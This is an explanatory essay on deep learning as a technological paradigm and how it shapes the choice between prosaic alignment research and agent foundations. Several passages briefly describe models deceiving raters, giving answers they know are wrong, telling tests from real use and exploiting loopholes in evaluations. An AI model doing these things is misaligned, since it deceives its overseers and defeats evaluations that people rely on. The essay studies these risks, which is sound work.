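# Deep learning as a technological paradigm and its effect on the direction of AI alignment research

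## What are the two kinds of alignment research in question?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are built this way. Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Two branches of that research differ greatly in how much they depend on deep learning. Researchers in prosaic alignment assume that advanced AI will come from roughly today's machine-learning methods, and they work on those methods. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what a goal-directed reasoner is, and its researchers want results that hold however the reasoner is built.

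### How a deep-learning system is made

A deep-learning model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, or parameter, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has many billions of weights. To train the network, engineers feed it examples and measure how far its outputs fall short of a chosen target. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody chooses what the layers will respond to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers might come to detect edges and whose later ones might detect whole faces.

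Training a system such as ChatGPT has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers make it into one by showing it good answers to imitate and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

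Scaling means improving AI mainly by adding computation, data and model size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the past decade's gains to larger training runs, but a growing share since the start of 2025 to post-training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers are mostly changing where they use computation rather than using less of it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

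Nobody writes the finished system's goals into it. Developers choose a training target, such as predicting text or earning high ratings, and they may also write out principles and train the model to follow them. Training produces a set of weights that scored well, but more than one disposition can score well on the same examples. If human raters reward answers they judge to be true, a model that aims at truth will do well, and so will a model that aims at whatever the raters will believe. The two models get the same ratings wherever the raters cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one, and nobody can tell which model they have by reading the weights as they would read a program.

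In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) illustrate misalignment with almost the same case, in which a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny but that it knows are wrong. They define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover a bias learned in training as well as deliberate deceit.

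### Prosaic alignment

Prosaic alignment research is based on the view that advanced AI may arrive without any new idea about how intelligence works, so researchers can study its problems on existing systems. DeepMind, for example, finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so its plan favours measures that engineers can easily add to current training methods. The plan also assumes that capabilities will not leap ahead in a single step. If that holds, researchers can test a method on one generation of models, find out where it fails, and fix it before the next generation is much more capable.

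Much of the work concerns training on feedback. Ratings help only when the rater can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people checking them. Shah and colleagues therefore put "amplified oversight" first, which means using AI systems to help people judge the outputs of other AI systems. Developers can train the model on these better judgments. They must then work out which tasks need oversight for the model to behave well on the rest. Under the plan, developers also monitor the model and limit its access, as a company might with an employee it does not trust, in case training has left it with the wrong aims.

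Evaluation research tries to find out what a model can and will do. A team writes a set of tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, and decides in advance what score would make safeguards necessary. Other teams then attack the safeguards. Shah and colleagues would give these attackers an unfair advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real adversary may try much harder than a tester does. Evaluation is limited because a model may behave differently in real use than in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

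Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns of activity inside a network correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning. A monitor that reads those patterns might catch something that the model's written answer conceals. In principle, this is how one would tell a truthful model from a merely convincing one. The DeepMind plan gives interpretability a more modest role, listing it among the aids that strengthen other defences.

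All of this work is done on trained models. This is a great practical advantage, because researchers can find out fairly soon by experiment whether a method helped. It also means the evidence concerns the models that happen to exist.

### Agent foundations

The other branch grew up largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its programme. The paper called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and argued that testing could not justify confidence in a system's alignment unless somebody also understood why it should keep working outside the test. In one of its examples, a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of the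 circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. If the experimenters had run the search in a simulation containing only the parts they thought relevant, it could not have found that solution, and they would have had no warning of it.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of general intelligence comparable to Claude Shannon's account of chess. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No machine can build the full tree, but practical chess programs approximate this search, and without Shannon's description one could hardly explain why a given shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence lacked any such description, and that where mistakes could kill people, researchers had to work out certain parts of the theory before applying it.

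One missing part concerns uncertainty about logic. Ordinary probability theory deals well with a coin that nobody has looked at yet, but badly with a question such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which people can settle by thought alone but most have not worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the problem. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. Probability theory requires that whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

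"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price of the share. The prices count as reasonable if no trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. The condition covers only strategies that a computer can work out efficiently (in "polynomial time"), but many other properties follow from it. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, for example, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each one being a 7. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the condition, but calls it "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

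A second gap appears when the reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Most formal theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and her own decision is one of the facts about it.

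This causes trouble even in very easy cases. Suppose an agent that knows its own program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The program searches for a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If there were a proof of this statement, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the ten. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem any statement that provably has this property is itself provable. So the agent takes the five if it has enough time to search. People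 do not make this mistake, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet knows how to write down.

Another question is whether an agent's goals survive when it rewrites itself or builds a successor. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt et al. (2016) found that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that judged the future by the goals it would hold then could succeed by adopting goals that are trivial to meet. But anticipating the consequences is hard when the new version is more intelligent than the old one, a case Fallenstein and Soares studied in *Vingean Reflection*. If the agent could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter. The agent therefore has to trust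 the successor on more general grounds, such as that they reason in the same way and that this reasoning is sound. An agent that relies on formal proof cannot establish this for a successor that uses the same formal system, because Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved first results for them in *Understanding Trust*. The simplest concerns an agent that decides all at once what it will do in every possible situation. For each plan that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If only outward behaviour affects how well things turn out, the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself. They were not very satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles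 everything in a single decision has no later self whose choices it must trust. They also write that theorems like these are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

None of these results depends on neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would raise, whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. As a result, no obvious experiment on a current model would show whether the work is on the right track. The two branches also disagree about which research people can leave to AI. Shah and colleagues allow for AI systems taking over more of the safety research as progress speeds up. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought it unsafe to delegate them, since an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design a system without one.

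### Kuhn's vocabulary and the two questions

Researchers who argue about the balance between these branches often borrow terms from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. In Kuhn's primary sense, a paradigm is an impressive solution to a problem that later scientists use as a model for their own work. In the wider sense, it is the framework of theories, values and standards that a scientific community shares. In normal science, scientists use the paradigm's tools to solve the puzzles it defines, without testing the paradigm itself. An anomaly is a result that resists their efforts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn thought that anomalies which defeat even the best practitioners eventually weaken confidence in the paradigm and cause a crisis, in which scientists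 consider rival approaches and may adopt one of them. Until then, scientists stay with a paradigm largely because of the further solutions it promises, and normal science discourages radical alternatives.

Historians and economists of technology have since applied the idea of a paradigm to engineering, where a community shares a model of which problems to solve and how. Deep learning driven by scaling looks at first sight like a strong candidate, and alignment researchers work under its influence. Does its dominance narrow what they regard as feasible, so that methods for today's models look promising and work like *Logical Induction* looks hopeless, regardless of their merits? And could AI and its safety research stay on the same course even if good reasons appeared to expect the present methods to fail?

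## What is a technological paradigm, and is scaling-based deep learning one?

The historian Edward Constant applied Kuhn's idea to engineering in a 1973 article and developed it in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He wanted to explain how aircraft makers came to replace the piston engine with the jet, and thought that neither a lone genius nor a new combination of old parts could account for it. He defined a technological paradigm, as quoted in Hronszky's *Technological "Paradigms"*, as "an accepted mode of technical operation", meaning the conventional system that a community of practitioners recognises as the normal way to do a job. A paradigm includes the machines, engineers' reasons for building them that way, their methods and instruments, and a shared way of looking at the technology, all of which practitioners pass on to newcomers.

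Most of the time these engineers do the equivalent of Kuhn's normal science. In Constant's model, they look for a different system when the current one observably fails at what people ask of it, which is called functional failure. They also look for one when the current system still works but science gives them reason to expect that it will fail or that an alternative would be far better. Constant called this a presumptive anomaly, and the turbojet was his main example.

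*In search of useful theory of innovation* (Nelson and Winter, 1977) developed a similar idea in economics, the "technological regime", meaning engineers' beliefs about what is feasible or at least worth attempting. Its example was the DC-3, a 1930s American airliner with a metal skin, low wings and piston engines. Engineers had firm ideas about the design's potential, and for more than two decades most innovation in airliners went into exploiting it through better engines, larger aircraft and lower running costs. Nelson and Winter also noticed some directions of improvement that recur across many industries. One of these "natural trajectories" is the steady exploitation of economies of scale.

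### Paradigm, trajectory and exclusion effect

Economists now usually start from the definition in Dosi (1982), *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. A paradigm is a model of how to solve selected technological problems, using selected principles from the natural sciences and selected material technologies. The theory depends on Dosi's word "selected", because engineers who settle on some problems, principles and materials also set others aside.

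Dosi used semiconductors as an example. The task was to amplify and switch electrical signals. Engineers chose silicon as the material and exploited particular electrical effects in it. They judged progress by measures such as the number of components on a chip, switching speed and cost per unit. A technological trajectory is the path of ordinary problem-solving within a paradigm, and progress along it means better trade-offs among the quantities that the paradigm has made important.

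Engineers and their organisations focus their effort and imagination quite precisely, which leaves them "blind" to other technological possibilities. Dosi called this the "exclusion effect". It applies to designs that engineers never compare with the alternatives, or compare only after the paradigm has fixed what counts as better. This is a stronger claim than that engineers have preferences, since a team that compares two designs and picks the better one has excluded nothing in Dosi's sense.

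Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, made the theory easier to test. They argued that a paradigm produces basic models of an artefact, whose improvement one can track in measurable characteristics, such as an aircraft's take-off weight, speed and range. They also predicted that the direction of improvement would hold under quite different market conditions. They rejected the standard economic assumption that when an input becomes expensive, firms can choose another technique from a menu open to everyone. Much technological knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it in practice without being able to write it down, so a firm can know of a better technique and be unable to use it. Firms therefore search close to what they already do. A large change in prices may speed up or redirect the search somewhat, but it mostly stays within narrow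 paths set by the underlying knowledge. When the direction does break, that knowledge should have changed radically.

### Where technology differs from science

Constant saw that the parallel with Kuhn was imperfect. Cost matters in engineering in a way it doesn't in physics, and engineers often stop at a solution that is good enough. Technologies are also more hierarchical than sciences, with engines inside aircraft and turbines inside engines, and each level can have its own paradigm. Hronszky adds that science and engineering differ in purpose. A scientist who cannot solve a problem can shrink it to fit the available tools, but an engineer usually has to deliver what someone ordered, by a deadline.

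The community is different too, because Constant counted manufacturers, civilian and military users, and government agencies among the practitioners. Hronszky objects that such a group exists mainly to make, use and regulate things and learns only as a by-product, so one should not treat all its members as the people whose knowledge changes the technology. The objection matters in AI, where the wider community includes chip makers, cloud companies, investors and customers. Many of them can affect what researchers work on without having any view about how a network should learn.

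The most important difference for the exclusion effect is that technological paradigms constantly compete with each other, whereas Kuhn's normal science has one dominant paradigm. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, describe many simultaneous efforts to advance a technology, with winners and losers emerging only afterwards because inventors forecast poorly. If this is right, we should expect someone to be working on nearly every serious alternative. An exclusion effect could still exist, since an organisation may miss something that a rival sees, but it would be a matter of degree and would depend heavily on whether alternatives had a protected place to develop. Arie Rip and Henk van den Belt, whom Hronszky cites, made this point about social niches that shelter a young paradigm from short-sighted selection.

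The philosopher Gary Gutting raised a more basic objection in 1980, arguing that most attempts to find paradigms outside the natural sciences led only to trivial analogies, such as the announcement that some field has a "supertheory". Hronszky agrees about most of them but thinks technology is an exception, partly because Constant and the economists had to change the concept to make it fit. Gutting also thought Constant had missed how much Kuhn relied on exemplars, the concrete achievements that later workers copy. Nelson and Winter's DC-3 is closer to an exemplar, though Hronszky points out that its influence differed from that of Newton's mechanics. Scientists applied Newton's principles to new fields, whereas aircraft makers mostly produced variations on the same machine.

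Gutting's complaint is a good standard for judging the AI case. Calling deep learning a paradigm is easy and common. The label is informative only if each part of the definition fits deep learning separately, and if at least one part could have failed to fit.

### Problems, principles and materials

Deep learning's choice of problems fits the idea of a technological paradigm very well. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as explicit rules. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed bacterial infections by applying hundreds of rules drawn from medical experts. Improving such a program required better rules and better ways of representing what the experts knew. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026), an economic study of the industry, describes how this changed. In a deep-learning system, the knowledge is spread across the weights, so engineers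 no longer need to decide how a machine should represent an infection. They look for gains in data, model size and efficient computation, and they recast translation, programming and conversation as predicting text or pursuing a reward.

Deep learning's principles fit Dosi's account less well, because he wanted them to come from the natural sciences. Deep learning draws mostly on statistics and optimisation, and engineers have no established theory that predicts how well a new network will perform. The mismatch is not serious, because other technologies have the same limitation to a lesser degree. Dosi and Nelson quote the economist Keith Pavitt, who wrote that theory is useful to engineers but can rarely predict an artefact's performance well enough to save them from building and testing prototypes. Deep learning practitioners do share a working principle, which is to train a large network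 to reduce a measured error. They also share a heuristic that the computer scientist Rich Sutton stated in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019): general methods that exploit growing computation have in the long run beaten methods with human knowledge of the problem built in.

The materials are graphics chips and their successors, very large data centres, and huge collections of text and images. Training deep networks became practical only because the chips do many simple calculations in parallel. Moggi describes access to large clusters of these chips as a prerequisite for building leading models.

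Dosi's concept also covers the firms, laboratories and government bodies that grow up around a technology, and *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses it to explain AI regulation. Under the dominant set of assumptions, which Kembery calls "Big Compute", capability grows with computation, so powerful models come from a few visible companies with expensive data centres. This makes regulation easier because governments have few developers to watch and can use the size of a training run as an early indication of a model's capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of training computation to identify models that need closer attention. Chips are also physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count and restrict them.

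Kembery's dissertation argues that these tools could stop working because small models could become dangerous, developers could train across scattered computers, and anyone could modify a model whose weights are public. Kembery calls this a rival "Proliferation" paradigm, but "paradigm" seems too strong by Dosi's criteria. The models are mostly smaller, cheaper or more widely available versions of the same kind of network, and the differences are in who can have them and how easily a government can see them. The argument about regulation still holds, because a safeguard can depend on a feature of the technology, such as its high cost, that engineers are trying hard to remove.

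### A direction one can measure

The best evidence that deep learning has a trajectory is that its practitioners have an equation for it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted their results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, at rates that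 the exponents α and β determine.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and could not reproduce this fit. They calculated that error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

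We can use these corrected constants to calculate the effect of ten times more computation. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the computation can multiply both N and D by about 3.16, the square root of ten. An almost even split like this is close to optimal when the two exponents are nearly equal. The starting point below is Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

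| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss from finite model size, A/N^α | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Loss from finite data, B/D^β | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The total falls by less than 3%. In more familiar terms, the smaller model is on average as uncertain about the next token as somebody choosing among 7.2 equally likely options, and the larger one as somebody choosing among 6.8. No amount of scaling could bring this below about 6.2. It is more informative to look at the part of the loss that scaling can remove, which falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. If the developer always divides the budget well, this part is proportional to the computation raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), or about −0.18.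 So every further tenfold increase removes another third of what is left, and halving it takes about fifty times the computation. (With the constants published in 2022, it would take about ninety.)

These returns diminish steeply, but scaling still appeals to developers because they can predict the returns. A company can fit the curve to small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. The company cannot use the formula to predict what the larger model will be able to do, since small reductions in loss can go with large changes in what people can use a model for. But the formula does reduce the problem of making progress to a question of how much to spend, which is rarely possible in research.

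The history of the formula also illustrates normal work inside a paradigm. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. Developers did so, and their models became too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that Chinchilla did better than Gopher with roughly the same computation, although Gopher was four times larger and was trained on less than a quarter as much data. This fits Cimoli and Dosi's expectation that technical change is driven partly by imbalances it creates, as when a faster machine tool needs harder cutting materials. Developers responded to the finding about Gopher by changing the ratio of data to model size, and continued to scale rather than doubting the approach.

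Developers have since moved away from the formula's optimum because of cost. The formula counts only the cost of training, but a company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for each use, and a smaller model costs less to run. Meta therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Constant thought this role for economic criteria set technology apart from science.

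The formula covers pre-training with one recipe on one kind of data, so it describes only part of the trajectory. Better algorithms shift the whole curve. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months (plausible range 5.3 to 13 months). At the central rate, 28 months of better algorithms have the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. Post-training also has its own relation between effort and results. The measurable direction is therefore a family of curves, most of which have computation on the horizontal axis.

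### What does deep learning exclude?

The evidence for exclusion is much less direct. Moggi calls scaling the industry's dominant search heuristic and argues that early choices about architecture, data and infrastructure make other directions steadily harder to pursue. This is plausible and consistent with his account of symbolic AI, whose heuristics also made some lines of research visible and left others practically out of reach. But he studies industrial concentration and does not measure what researchers overlooked.

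Cimoli and Dosi predict that high prices make engineers search harder for improvements close to the technology they already have, and deep learning offers a partial test. Computation for leading models is very expensive, which creates a strong incentive to find another way of building AI. Kembery surveys what researchers have done to make models cheaper. They store the weights with fewer digits, delete connections that contribute little, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and build networks that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one query. Even the most radical item in the survey, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which replaces the usual simple units with learned functions, is still a network trained on data. The high price led engineers to improve what they already had, as predicted, but this is weak evidence because Kembery was looking for ways to shrink existing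 kinds of model and would naturally have found those.

The disappearance of many alternatives can also be explained by researchers learning from experience, rather than by blindness. Researchers tried symbolic AI for thirty years and found that writing down knowledge was slow and expensive, and that the resulting programs broke when their input was ambiguous or noisy. In the 1990s and 2000s, several approaches competed, including support vector machines (which separate examples into classes by drawing the widest possible boundary between them), probabilistic models and early neural networks. Deep networks then beat the others in image and speech recognition.

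The older techniques are still in use. Moggi notes that AI agents combine a language model with memory, planning modules and conventional software tools. Engineers freely use explicit search and logic where these help a trained network. But plans to build general intelligence without training a large network as the main step have become rare at the leading companies.

Deep learning clearly meets the definition on problems, materials and a measurable direction, and meets it well enough on principles. The evidence for exclusion of other approaches is ambiguous. Research effort has concentrated on deep learning, as the theory predicts, but this could equally be the result of a fair contest. Cases where researchers dismissed an approach without trying it, or judged it by a standard that only the dominant approach could meet, would help distinguish the two explanations. Agent foundations is a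 candidate because it never took part in the contest. Image recognition and text prediction tested ways of making machines capable, but no comparable contest has tested ways of understanding what a capable machine would aim at.

### Is AI only the latest stage of information technology?

Some economists doubt that AI has a paradigm of its own. They see it as a continuation of the information and communication technology (ICT) paradigm, which began with microelectronics and continued with personal computers and the internet. AI runs on the same chips and networks, and has improved largely because processing power, storage and data became cheaper. Companies that already had ICT patents are also more likely to patent in AI.

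Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, tested this with patents from 2000 to 2016. They reasoned from earlier technological revolutions that a new paradigm should spread beyond the industry it started in, bring in young firms, change the ranking of leading innovators and help people invent other things. Their data cover about 100,000 AI inventions from 23,915 companies, universities and other applicants. The working-paper version, *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* (2024), describes the data in detail.

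All four signs were present. The share of AI patents from core ICT industries fell from around half in the early 2000s to about 35% by the mid-2010s. The fifty most active applicants' share of each year's AI patents fell from about half to under 30%. By the mid-2010s, almost 70% of the applicants in a given year were patenting in AI for the first time, and their average age had dropped from 19 years to 12. Applicants also filed 79% more patents outside AI in the three years after their first AI patent than in the three years before, compared with a normal three-year rise of about 6%. This last comparison is weak, as Damioli and colleagues partly acknowledge, since it lacks a control group and a company may well take up AI because it is expanding anyway.

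They concluded that AI may be producing a paradigm shift. The published abstract, unlike the working paper, adds "or, at least, a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm". The data stop a year before the invention of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Because the search terms covered AI in general, the patents include methods that deep learning has since displaced. At most, the study shows that AI was behaving like a young paradigm before scaling became the main strategy.

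Moggi disagrees, treating AI as the third "regime" within a paradigm based on semiconductors, after the internet and digital platforms. He also emphasises that the industry is becoming more concentrated. A few companies now control chips, cloud computing and leading models, because larger models attract more users, data and money (increasing returns). This does not directly contradict the falling concentration in the patent study, which counts everyone who files a patent, while Moggi is concerned with the few who can train a leading model. Damioli and colleagues also expect newcomers to flourish when a paradigm is young and large incumbents to take over as it settles, so the two studies could describe earlier and later stages of the same paradigm. But if the theory can accommodate both falling and rising concentration, neither trend is much evidence for it.

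Most of the dispute comes from using "paradigm" for changes of different sizes. Damioli and colleagues mean changes that come every fifty or sixty years and reorganise whole economies, as steam and electricity did. In this sense AI may belong to the age of the microchip, or it may be too early to say, but the answer makes little difference to the question about safety research. MYCIN and modern language models both run on silicon, and the ICT paradigm covers them equally well. Yet a safety researcher could have read MYCIN's rules one by one, and nobody can read a language model's weights that way. Deep learning can be a paradigm for building AI within a larger paradigm for processing information, just as the piston engine was one way of powering an aircraft. This fits Constant's point about hierarchy and Hronszky's suggestion that a technological tradition is better thought of as a system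 of paradigms than as a single one.

### Which paradigm?

A harder problem is that people in AI use "the paradigm" at several levels, for deep learning, for transformers, for pre-training on text and, more recently, for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. This is the looseness that Gutting complained about, and it lets an author defend almost any claim by switching between meanings. For example, an author can argue that the field cannot change by pointing to neural networks, which have dominated for over a decade, and then answer the objection that safety methods have had to change by pointing to the new reinforcement-learning paradigm.

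Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, make the most careful case for a narrower use of the term. They call the transformer a paradigm "in a limited but substantive Kuhnian sense", meaning that it is an exemplar that attracted a large community and left it plenty of problems to work on. Their argument is based on how a transformer processes text. In a simple neural network, training fixes the weights, and the network then applies the same transformations to every input. A transformer also has fixed weights, but it uses some of them to compute new matrices from the input text, and then uses those matrices as the weights of further transformations. Giunti and Garavaglia regard this way of adapting processing to the input as a new principle of inference.

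Giunti and Garavaglia illustrate this with a Turing test of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in which a human judge talked to the model and a person and had to decide which was which. Judges took the model for the human in 72.8% of 254 tests when it had a 187-word prompt describing a personality and writing style, and in 35.5% of 141 tests when it had a 21-word prompt that only asked it to convince them. The difference is striking, but it adds little support to the argument, since any program can behave very differently on different inputs, even one whose transformations never change. Giunti and Garavaglia do not offer it as a test of the argument. They also acknowledge that earlier networks had generated weights in this way, and that the transformer emerged within deep learning without a complete break.

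Dosi's definition helps sort these candidates by how many of its elements changed at each step. The move from symbolic AI to deep learning changed almost all of them: the problem engineers set themselves, the principles they used to solve it, the data and hardware they needed, and the way they measured progress. The transformer changed the design of the network, but engineers still trained it in the same way on the same kind of chip, and its main advantage was that it made scaling easier. The recent growth of reinforcement learning changed the training target, but developers still pursued it with large networks and more computation. Moggi similarly judges that large language models extended the existing approach to learning without replacing it. Transformers and reinforcement learning are best seen as important turns in a trajectory within one paradigm, deep learning improved by scaling.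 Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes that the current paradigm will continue, and by that it means something close to this one.

A claim about how the paradigm affects alignment research has to hold at the same level. An argument that the dominance of deep learning makes agent foundations look hopeless, for example, has to rest on features that have survived every change so far, chiefly that developers get a system's behaviour by training and learn about it by experiment. The same applies to the argument that AI could stay on its present course after good reasons to leave it had appeared. Switching from transformers to some other trained network would not count as leaving that course.

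Many claims about particular safety methods depend on something narrower than the paradigm. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while models reason in writing, and a different kind of neural network could end that without a change of paradigm. Limiting training computation works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Many safety methods can therefore fail while deep learning keeps improving, and some could in principle still work if deep learning were replaced.

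## How does reliance on deep learning decide which safety approaches look feasible?

Safety researchers have limited time and staff, so they choose the work most likely to help with the AI systems they expect. When they set a theory aside, it is seldom because somebody has refuted it. Researchers who expect deep learning tend to choose methods that work on trained networks. This steering of safety research toward approaches that fit the dominant technology is called channeling. It can happen without anyone noticing, as in Dosi's exclusion effect, but it can also come from careful reasoning by people who know the alternatives. This section starts with Google DeepMind's safety plan because its researchers wrote down their reasoning.

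### From a forecast to a research plan

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and inventing algorithms that get more out of both. Search means examining many possibilities before choosing one, as a Go program does with moves. They also include in the paradigm the software around a model, such as tools that let it act as an agent. The definition would cover a replacement for the transformer or a new form of reinforcement learning.

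Their "current paradigm continuation assumption" is that this will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They argue for it in detail only up to 2030, because they cannot make well-informed estimates much further ahead. They say nobody can plan for the risks of AI without some idea of how developers will build it. The assumption gives them another reason to prefer measures that fit current training methods, an approach they call "anytime" because developers could put the measures in place at short notice.

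Much of the plan follows from the role of learning and search. Both need a signal that distinguishes good actions from bad ones, which is why amplified oversight comes first in the plan. In one form, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. But even an accurate signal covers only the situations that come up in training, and producing it will take a lot of resources. Shah and colleagues therefore want to train on a wider range of situations, especially ones that make the model fail. They also want a lightweight monitor to check everything and pass suspicious cases to one that uses more resources. Both measures work better if models can tell when they are uncertain, so the plan includes research on that too. Developers would need these methods much less if they could write a system's goals directly into it.

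Shah and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could be false: progress could stall, or another paradigm could take over. They argue against a stall on the grounds that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, can plausibly continue at historical rates for five years, and will keep producing meaningful gains. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. They cite Sevilla and colleagues, who found that a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 was technically feasible.

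Their other three claims concern the disadvantages of alternatives:

- The current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital. The cost of training leading systems had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera drew 6.8 million enrolments in 2023.
- While it keeps delivering, companies have less reason to invest elsewhere. Alternatives are riskier and slower to pay off, and a switch could leave expensive data centres without a use. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a pull in the other direction, since rising costs make a cheaper paradigm more attractive.
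- No mature alternative shows anything like the same promise.

Only the claim about mature alternatives concerns how good other approaches are. The claims about expertise and investment could be true even if someone had already thought of a better way to build AI. They are still good reasons for a forecast, because money and skills affect which technology wins. But the forecast determines which safety research gets priority, so facts about data centres and course enrolments become reasons to give lower priority to safety methods that do not fit deep learning.

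The plan openly considers what happens if its assumptions are wrong. If progress stalls, the approach fails "relatively gracefully", because the dangerous capabilities would probably not arrive either. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" and the approach would need a fundamental rethink. The plan also describes agent foundations, formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) and the science of deep learning as worthwhile longer-term bets. It considers theory but leaves it out of the main approach, largely out of doubt that general guarantees will be ready in time, so this is not blindness in Dosi's sense.

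### What can researchers test today?

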